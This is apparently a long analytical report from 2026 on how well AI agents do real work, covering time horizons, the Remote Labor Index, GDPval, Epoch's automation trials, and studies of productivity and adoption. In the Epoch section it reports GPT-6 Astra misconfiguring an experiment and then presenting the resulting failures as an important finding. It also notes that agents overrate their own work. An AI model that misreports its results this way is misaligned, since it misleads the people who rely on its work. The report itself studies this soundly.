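OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The success rates understate progress if staff now give agents harder work, but overstate it if staff have learned to avoid tasks the agents would fail.

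Naam compared figures like these with what the benchmarks would predict. He looked up the scores of the models the companies' staff were using on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and converted them into time horizons on METR's scale. Faisal reports that Naam's time horizons for the companies' real tasks, at 80% success, were about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 times longer for Google, at roughly six hours, and 33 times longer for OpenAI, at roughly nine hours. The nine-minute figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document about the model's design and testing, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists as last updated on 13 October.

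Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, but those use an estimate for the best model available on 1 September, so they combine the gap between tests and work with the gap between one model and another. The ratios of 33 and 41 are the ones to examine, and Naam lists three of readers' objections to them.

One concern is that converting ECI scores to time horizons could easily go wrong for models much better than those METR had measured well. A rough check is possible without the index. Suppose OpenAI's staff were using models about as good as GPT-6 Astra, with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and that the 80% horizon is about 11 times shorter, as it was for Opus 4.5. The 80% horizon would then be about 3.7 hours, which is 14 times the 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The gap shrinks by more than half but remains large.

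Nothing public suggests that Anthropic is far enough ahead of OpenAI to explain the 33-fold gap, which is equivalent to 18 months of progress at a doubling every 3.6 months. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed doesn't settle the matter. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the finding refers to progress on the ECI, and Naam's complaint is that such scores no longer track real work. Anthropic could answer Naam by publishing success rates like OpenAI's, and he fairly criticises the company for not having done so.

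The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Staff sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, because the data don't exist or the idea is wrong, whereas METR takes care to remove such tasks from its test. If a tenth of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, excluding them would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26. If a fifth were impossible, excluding them would raise it to 44 minutes and lower Naam's ratio from 33 to 12.

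METR and OpenAI may also measure task length differently. METR counts the hours a newcomer to the task would need. If OpenAI counts the hours its own researchers would need, the same work will count as shorter, because they already know the code. If these researchers were three times as fast as newcomers and a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the 33-fold difference in horizons would shrink to about fourfold. Nobody has published either figure, so it isn't known whether these factors explain the gap. But the calculation shows that a 33-fold difference in horizons needn't mean a 33-fold difference in ability.

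Naam is right about the direction. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original test, according to Newsroom America. For a forecast to 2036, his claim that the gap is growing matters more than the gap's size, and projections depend heavily on the success rate chosen. If the implied horizons in the table kept growing as they did from March to October, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks would reach a working year in late 2030, but the 80% horizon would not reach a working week until about the start of 2038. Seven months of data from one company can't support either extrapolation, but an optimist and a sceptic can both find support in the same figures.

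OpenAI's researchers also find agents extremely valuable despite their low reliability. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. When OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These stated preferences probably overstate the agents' value, since they come from people who build the product. The researchers can also choose which tasks to hand over and step in when an agent gets stuck, whereas a client who pays for a finished job expects whoever takes it on to handle such problems. In OpenAI's data for the first half of the year, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a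 milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

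## How much paid work agents finish to a professional standard

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, have measured how often agents can complete freelance work, such as an animated advertisement, to the standard a paying client would expect. The best agent's score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. Other tests of professional work give very different figures for the same models, partly because the tasks differ and partly because the methods of judging the results differ.

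### Real freelance projects

To build the Remote Labor Index (RLI), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They started with 550 projects and kept 240, including a few from outside Upwork. Each project has a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The professionals reported that the projects took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. The median price was $200 and the mean about $630.

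An agent receives the brief and the files and works without asking the client any questions. Human judges then decide whether its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The agents of 2025 mostly failed in obvious ways. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* attributes 45.6% of failures to poor quality, such as childlike drawings, and 35.7% to incomplete work, such as videos that stopped early. Corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files accounted for 17.6%, and some projects failed in more than one way. The few successes were mainly in audio editing, logos and other images, written reports and data retrieval.

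Three judges vote on each project, and they agree about 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it seems, because nearly every project failed at first. Two judges who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. Agents now produce more borderline work, so agreement on that work matters much more than it did.

The 240 projects are also not a fair sample of remote work. They cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and lean towards design, video and 3D models, because judges have to be able to see or hear the result. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end software development, one of the things agents do best, which probably lowers the score, but also tutoring, customer service and any other work that involves dealing with a client, which probably raises it. The professionals may have sold them samples they were proud of, in which case the agents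 face a higher standard than the typical freelancer meets.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The July figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last column shows each rate as a number of projects.

| Agent or model | Result published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
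|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

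Fable 5 originally scored 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, judges could score only 218 of the projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6%. Its current score of 15.8% is consistent with 38 successes in the full set.

A more serious difficulty is that the test conditions changed along with the models. In 2025 an agent had one hour and at most $30 for each project. By July it had up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety had also added a second agent as a critic, which opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it accepts it or the budget runs out. This helps because agents tend to overrate their own work.

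Better test conditions must therefore explain part of the rise since 2025, but probably not most of it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the testers extended the time limit and installed more software. In July all three new models had a critic, but Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8. Fable 5's larger budget doesn't mean it did three times as much work, because it also costs more per token.

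The odds of success are a better guide to the trend than the percentage of projects passed, which can't keep doubling. The odds rose from 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10 over 13 months. If they kept growing at that rate, the best agent would pass 90% of the projects by September 2027. At a tenth of that rate, it would do so in early 2035, still before the end of 2036. But the remaining projects might be hard in ways that more of the same progress doesn't fix. In July, agents still couldn't transcribe music or play-test a game in real time, both of which a skilled person can do fairly quickly.

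Those examples also explain why time horizons don't apply to this work. In July the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer in human hours. An agent can produce hours' worth of digital art in minutes but fail at a short job that needs a good ear. METR's time horizon of a working week in software therefore doesn't show that agents can do any freelance job that takes a week.

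### Automatic checks overrate the work

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to build an AI judge, a strong agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers set its strictness so that it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, roughly the same share that human judges had passed. Then they gave it work from two models they hadn't used to set the strictness.

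| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge put the models in nearly the right order but overrated these two by factors of 2.9 and 2.3. One project shows how an AI judge can overrate work. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of the room, then used an image generator to produce a good-looking picture that didn't come from the 3D model. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have noticed the mismatch. But agents are still poor at operating 3D software, so an AI judge tends to miss the same faults that an AI worker leaves in its work.

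METR found a similar gap in programming, where agents' work is usually graded by automatic tests. In 2026 it asked open-source maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review agents' solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. All the solutions had passed the benchmark's tests, but the maintainers would have rejected about half. A program can work correctly and still be hard to read, break the project's conventions or cause trouble elsewhere. If an agent passes the tests 80% of the time and maintainers reject half of what passes, 40% of its work is usable as it stands.

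The agents in that study were from 2024 and 2025, and unlike human contributors, they couldn't revise their work in response to a reviewer's comments. Newer agents that get feedback from a critic would probably do better. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat an agent's score on a coding benchmark as the share of a programmer's work it can finish.

### Why GDPval gives much higher scores

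OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, experts compare a person's work with a model's without knowing which is which, and judge whether one is better or the two are equally good.

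In the autumn of 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals on GDPval. By February 2026, experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work 60% of the time and called it a tie another 14%, for a total of 74%. The best RLI score that month was 4%. The gap is similarly large for a single model, as GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest effort setting and 2.5% on the RLI at medium effort.

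*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, compared the two benchmarks with a third, APEX-Agents.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Past freelance projects | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them, then made them harder for models |
| Typical work | Design, video, 3D models | Research and writing in 44 occupations | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law |
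| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Judges | People | People | An AI model with a list of facts to check |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

The RLI's low scores have been attributed to its longer projects and to models' general weakness with images, sound and video. The second explanation is more convincing, because the Center for AI Safety later found that longer RLI projects were no harder for agents than shorter ones. GDPval mostly calls for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle much better than a 3D design for a pair of earbuds. Agents were also at a disadvantage on the RLI because they worked on a Linux desktop, which doesn't run Photoshop, and had to use less capable programs.

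Experts comparing two documents may also be easier to please than clients, who have to use the work and may discover a wrong figure a week later. The RLI's judges have instructions to think like a customer instead of judging by appearance, but Brand and Burnham found little information about how GDPval's experts were encouraged to do this. A few GDPval tasks have also become easier over time. For example, a model asked to forecast the energy market for early 2025 can now look up what happened.

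APEX-Agents requires an agent to find the relevant files among duplicates, abandoned drafts and documents about other clients, whereas GDPval and the RLI give it everything it needs and little else. Although APEX-Agents tasks take people the least time of the three, the best model completed only 30% of them. That may be because the relevant files are hard to find, or because the people who wrote the tasks deliberately made them hard for models.

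OpenAI has since moved to longer assignments in an internal test called GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. That shows continued progress, but the tasks are different, so the result can't be added to the earlier series of scores that reached 74%. In another test, Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, which is more useful to an employer than an average over single tries.

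Brand and Burnham expect that even agents with near-perfect scores on all three benchmarks would change jobs more than replace them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. All three benchmarks start after someone has worked out what the client wants, and the client never asks for changes. That is a fair objection to reading 41.3% as the share of freelancers an agent could replace, but the figure still matters because a good deal of freelance work does arrive as a brief and a folder of files.

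### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

In February, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* described how its researcher Anson Ho gave agents tasks from his own job. The agents failed every task, though Ho expected them to succeed by the end of the decade. His colleagues then turned the idea into a regular test, the Epoch Automation Reports, which covers five kinds of work that staff often do, including graphic design and planning research. They mark the agents' work by the standards they would apply to a human employee's.

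In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is still a failure. Epoch would have rejected the same work from a person, or sent it back for revision, in every case. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Fable 5.1 produced a badly cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch's charts. GPT-6 Astra made a worse mistake in a pilot experiment on other models. It gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported this as an important finding about those models' abilities.

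The next generation of models didn't pass either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, and none met the standard for employees. One of them, Fable 5.2, could satisfy a freelance client two times in five but still couldn't take over these tasks at Epoch. Much of the difference is probably due to context. A freelance brief has to make sense to a stranger, whereas an Epoch researcher knows which experiments would interest colleagues and what the organisation's charts look like. Patel's argument about learning on the job predicts this pattern.

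However, agents failed every task partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents master, agents will always fail the rest, and the number of tasks removed would then measure progress better than the score. The tasks also come from the work of one small research organisation, so the results may not hold for an insurer or a law firm.

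### When partly acceptable work begins to pay

Hong and colleagues think results like theirs may explain why AI has had less economic effect than its benchmark scores suggest. A person still has to find and fix every fault in work that meets 65% of the criteria. Once an agent meets all of them, the person can hand over the task. Agents might therefore improve for a long time with little benefit, then bring a large gain when their work meets every criterion.

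Simple arithmetic shows when this would happen. Suppose a person needs *H* hours to do a job alone. With an agent, the person spends *c* hours checking the result and, if it isn't good enough, another *r* hours putting it right. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the average time per job is

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

and delegation saves time only if this is less than *H*. Take a job of 10 hours that takes 2 hours to check. The table gives the person's average time if repairs take 4 hours, and if failed work is so bad that the person has to start again. The first two success rates are close to the best RLI scores of July and November.

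| Agent's success rate | Hours per job, 4-hour repair | Hours per job, starting again |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5.4 | 10.4 |
| 41% | 4.4 | 7.9 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 2.5 |

If failed work is useless, delegating takes more time than it saves until the agent succeeds more than 20% of the time, but if repairs are quick, even an agent that usually fails is worth using. RLI scores don't show which failures could be repaired quickly, because a nearly perfect animation and an empty file count as the same failure. The scores may therefore understate how useful agents already are to a freelancer who can finish the agents' work.

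Fixing faulty work can also take more work than doing the original job. Someone who trusted GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment might have planned a month of research around a fault in its settings. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports a survey of 1,150 American workers by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory. In the previous month, 40% of them had received low-quality AI work that they or a colleague had to redo. The researchers estimated the loss at $9 million a year for a workforce of 10,000, or $900 a person.

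In the table, though, the gains grow steadily. However good the agent becomes, the person still spends two hours checking each job, so one person can never do more than five times as many jobs as before. A sudden jump comes when the person can stop checking every job. Suppose the agent succeeds 99% of the time. Checking every job takes about 2.1 hours per job, and checking one in ten takes about 0.2, so the same person can handle ten times as many. But about nine jobs in every thousand then reach the client with a fault nobody noticed, which may be fine for product pictures but not for tax returns. This is also roughly the point at which agents start to replace workers rather than assist them.

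Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Jones that people and AI working together will outperform either alone for a while, but that "as with chess it will eventually be more efficient to use AIs alone". Much other work is harder to judge than a chess game, which has a clear result. Dropping human checks on that work requires confidence that the agent rarely fails badly, and the evidence on reliability doesn't yet justify that confidence.

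An agent's failed attempts also cost money, which raises the cost of each success. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 limit on every RLI project, each success would have cost about $950, more than the average professional charged. At Fable 5.2's success rate, each success would have cost about $360. Most runs probably cost less than the limit, but a higher success rate lowers the cost of usable work even if token prices stay the same.

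Even if agents become good enough at each task suddenly, their effect on the economy may grow gradually. Thousands of kinds of work have different standards and checking costs, so agents would become good enough for them at different times. The total amount of work they could do would rise fairly smoothly unless a single advance made them good enough at many kinds at once. The rise from 17.9% to 41.3% of projects between two versions of Fable suggests that this can happen within one group of tasks, although the newer version still falls short on most of the projects.

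### How many occupations AI could help

These benchmarks cover a small part of the economy. GDPval's 44 occupations, for example, are less than 5% of those in the United States. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) tried to cover nearly all US occupations with EconEvals. It estimated exposure, meaning how much time AI could save on an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone is using AI for them.

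The researchers have a language model play a worker in the occupation, such as a restaurant host who takes reservations. The model breaks a task into steps and estimates how long each step takes with and without a chatbot. The researchers run this three times and take the median result. They count a task as exposed if the chatbot would save at least a quarter of the time.

By this measure, at least half the tasks are exposed in 46.6% of occupations. An older method, in which a model rates each task against a fixed list of AI abilities, gives 68.7%. Going through the steps of each task lowers the estimate because it reveals obstacles that a general description leaves out. For example, a restaurant host can use a chatbot to write a message but still has to call people when a table becomes free.

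The headline figure guarantees a smaller saving than it suggests. If all of an occupation's tasks take equal time, saving a quarter of the time on half of them frees one-eighth of the working week. The true saving could be well above that minimum, and agents can do more than the chatbots in the study. But a model generated the estimates for an imagined job, and nobody timed people doing the work.

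Wan and colleagues then compared exposure with Anthropic's data on what people use Claude for at work. Of 7,159 exposed tasks, 79.4% had little or no recorded use. They take this as a sign that adoption lags behind what AI can do, as it did with earlier technologies. This is plausible, but workers may also have tried AI on some of these tasks and found that it didn't help. In polling described in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, people who use AI at work mostly use it for only part of a task.

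The cut-off for "little" use exaggerates the gap too. A task falls below the cut-off if it makes up less than 0.0025% of work-related conversations on Claude's website. The government lists 18,796 tasks, so the average task would make up only about 0.005%. A task in a rare occupation could fall below the cut-off even if everyone in that occupation used Claude for it. The data also don't include ChatGPT or Gemini.

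When the simulated workers saved little time, the most common reason was that the task was physical. The main obstacles not inherent to chatbots were privacy rules and company software that the chatbot couldn't access. A firm could remove many of these obstacles by connecting an agent to its own systems, if it trusted the agent with that access.

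## What the tools do for workers, firms and national productivity

Researchers have tested whether AI saves time, which estimates of exposure can't show, by comparing programmers, support staff, consultants and whole firms that use it with similar ones that don't. Most of these studies find a gain, sometimes a large one. The gain in firms' accounts is much smaller, and nobody can yet identify a gain with confidence in national statistics.

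### Programmers were slower with AI, and are now probably faster

In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected to save time, as Fortune reported, and afterwards they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster. According to The Next Web, they lost time finding and fixing errors, steering the AI and waiting for it.

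Those tools are long out of date, and the trial is now useful mainly as a warning about self-reports. In August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code were becoming common, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero.

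METR considers both figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has two tasks like that and eight others that take two hours either way. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, but if the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial would show no effect.

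*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers could therefore partly predict which tasks would benefit, and the missing tasks would probably have raised the average speed-up. METR thinks AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but can't say by how much.

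Large employers can avoid part of this problem because they have records for every engineer. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reports that Microsoft engineers who took up command-line agents in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it adds the change to the project.) The gain lasted through all four months of data and was in addition to any gain from the older AI tools the engineers already had.

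The rise was larger at one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, and the company put no limit on what they could spend on AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers and found that output per active developer had roughly doubled by the tenth month. Some of that increase was part of a company-wide trend, so the paper's main estimate of the effect of AI is a 46% increase. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted, give increases of 14 to 18%, and neither estimate is statistically significant by the usual standard. He, Agarwal and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

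The company was close to an ideal site for AI, but the gain was still uneven. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes, which suggests that quality held up, but He and colleagues couldn't measure the value of the extra code.

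A better model may add less than its benchmark scores suggest. Developers had used Claude Fable 5 for just three days when a US export-control order cut it off for 19 days in June 2026. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used the weaker Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, a difference well within the range of chance. Hua also found that developers who switched models in ordinary upgrades during the year merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, also within the range of chance.

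But the merge rate had little room to rise. More than 90% of these developers' pull requests were already being merged, and in a sample of about 2,000, the developer who wrote the change had merged it in 95% of cases, usually without anyone else's approval. A developer who used the better model to attempt harder changes would look no more productive. Researchers have not agreed on an alternative measure. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes in the research on coding assistants, and a typical study uses five. Hua's result is good evidence against a sudden jump in the number of finished changes, but it provides little evidence about their value.

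### Support staff, consultants and advertisers

In the best-known study outside programming, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant. Productivity rose by 14 to 15% on average and by 34% among novices, according to the summary in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). The most experienced workers gained very little, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

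That assistant helped a person write to the customer. Alibaba has tested an agent that writes to the customer itself while a worker supervises, in a randomised trial with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that chats became shorter and that customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem. But customers rated the chats assigned to the agent much lower. Workers could usually rescue a chat when the agent failed for technical reasons, but when the customer was already angry, they tended to put in less effort and the chat went badly. Workers also had more attention for the customers the agent couldn't serve. The trial ran in August 2024, when fewer than 10% of chats were standard enough for the agent, so a current system might do much better.

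*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports another randomised trial, in which 2,234 people made advertisements with either a human or an AI partner. The human-AI teams made 50% more ads per worker than the all-human teams. Their ads had better text but not better images, and were more similar to one another.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured how much workers gain as language models improve. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, without AI or with one of 13 models released at different times. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute before bonuses, because they finished sooner. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%. Over roughly the same years, the length of task that agents could complete alone at least tripled each year, so models' abilities can grow far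 faster than the output of the people who use them.

Part of the reason is that people limited the quality of the result. On a seven-point scale, the strongest models working alone scored between 5 and 6, while people using a model scored about 4.35, whichever model they had. People improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse. If this holds more widely, a firm gains most from a strong model by letting it work without human editing, which the firm can do only if it trusts the result. Merali found much smaller gains on tasks that require several steps with outside tools, but participants had only a basic chatbot, so this is weak evidence about agents.

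Merali projects that continued progress could raise American productivity by about 20% over ten years. This looks too high on the paper's own figures, because the calculation treats a 175% rise in speed as a 175% saving in labour costs. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast saves 64% of the time. With that correction, the gain is about 8% if firms buy the same amount of work as before, and about 12% if they spend the same amount on it and so buy more.

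### How many firms and workers use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI run from under a fifth to nearly nine-tenths, mostly because researchers ask different people different questions. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American businesses every two weeks. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the survey asked only about AI in producing goods or services until November 2025, when it widened the question to any business function. The change makes it hard to tell whether the worrying decline of late 2025 continued, when Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that the employment-weighted share of firms using AI had slipped to 11%.

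On the new question, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a figure for all businesses, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) gives one that puts more weight on large firms. *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, covers executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) summarises its results. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), Goldman Sachs surveyed graduates of its own small-business programme. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers employees.

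| Survey | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 to May 2026 | US businesses | 17–20% |
| Census Bureau, November 2025 to January 2026 | US businesses, weighted by employment | 32% |
| *Firm Data on AI*, November 2025 to January 2026 | Executives at about 6,000 firms | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 2,473 small-business owners | 86% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | US employees | 53% a few times a year or more, 16% daily |

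Adoption is growing again, with the Census figure reaching about a quarter by December 2026. Most of it is shallow, however. Census data show that 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that only 18% of the AI-using small firms in Goldman's survey use agents. Gallup found that 14% of employees in organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation works, while 65% thought it had helped their productivity, though METR's first trial is a reason to discount the 65%.

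### Why saved time rarely becomes profit

Most firms report no effect of AI on their results yet. In *Firm Data on AI*, 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity from 2023 to 2025, and the average effect on sales per employee was 0.29%. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, no more than before. In Denmark, the economists Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved their users about 3% of their working time in 2023 and 2024, and the researchers ruled out an average effect above 1% on earnings or hours.

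A gain of 15% or more on a task may save only 3% of the working week because the task is a small part of it. Workers also don't turn all of the saved time into output. In a survey of small-business workers in MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 59% of AI users said they used the time to do more or better work, 28% to avoid overtime, and 23% to take breaks or deal with personal matters. The last two uses benefit workers but don't show up in their employer's accounts.

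Extra output can also pile up at the next stage, which was code review at the company He and colleagues studied. If the sales team can't sell features any faster, or customers can't absorb them, the engineers' extra work adds little revenue while the AI bill keeps growing.

Firms may not keep even a real cost saving. If every accountancy practice halves the time it needs for a tax return, practices will probably compete on price until their clients get most of the benefit. Productivity would then rise without profits rising, so the 37% in McKinsey's survey is a poor measure of AI's effect on the economy.

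Many firms also don't know where to use the tools. In a trial with 515 young, fast-growing companies, every firm received AI credits, access to leading models and technical training, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. *Mapping AI into Production* reports that this group found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue, while its demand for labour didn't change. The revenue gains were largest in the top tenth of firms, so a few big successes may account for much of the average. An insurer with thirty-year-old software also can't reorganise as easily as a startup. Still, the treatment was only information, and if information makes this much difference, the gains could spread quickly once good examples exist.

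### Employment, especially among the young

More than 90% of the executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* said AI had not affected their headcount from 2023 to 2025, and on average they expected it to cut employment by 0.7% by 2028. In Goldman's survey, 84% of owners using AI reported no change in staff, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also found little sign of job losses overall, but larger companies expect reductions, and demand is shifting from routine clerical work towards technical roles.

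Young workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

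The Canadian result suggests that a weak job market explains at least part of what the other two studies found. The French pattern is what one would expect if firms use AI to hire fewer people without dismissing anyone, which is cheaper than shrinking a department through dismissals. None of these effects is large enough to show up in national output, but they could matter later. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a "Missing Junior Loop", in which AI takes over entry-level work and fewer people gain the experience they would need to check what AI does.

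### The national figures

Output per hour in American business grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But quarterly figures vary widely and are revised. The government had just revised second-quarter growth from 1.4% to 2.1%, and The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026) gives 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025. Growth over a full year is steadier, at 1.9% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and 2.1% in the year after that.

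Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The improvement is respectable, but ChatGPT came out nearly three years into the newer period.

No official series separates out AI's contribution to productivity, so any estimate is indirect. Executives' answers in *Firm Data on AI* imply that AI adds about 0.1 percentage points a year, a seventh of the improvement since 2019, though the answers are averaged over four countries and executives may not notice everything their staff do. If the 32% of American employees who use AI at least a few times a week each saved 3% of their time, as in Denmark, and spent all the saved time working, output per hour would be about 1% higher, or roughly a quarter of a point a year since ChatGPT appeared. Programmers who use agents now save more than 3% of their time, but they are a small part of the workforce.

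Reuters, in the Business Times report, attributed the jump in 2025 partly to a boom in AI spending. This effect is separate from people getting more done with AI, because building a data centre adds to output even if nobody finds a good use for its chips.

### Unmeasured investment and the J-curve

People who expect large gains explain such ordinary figures with what Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a major technology has to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and rebuild its software, and national accounts record most of this work as a cost without recording what it creates.

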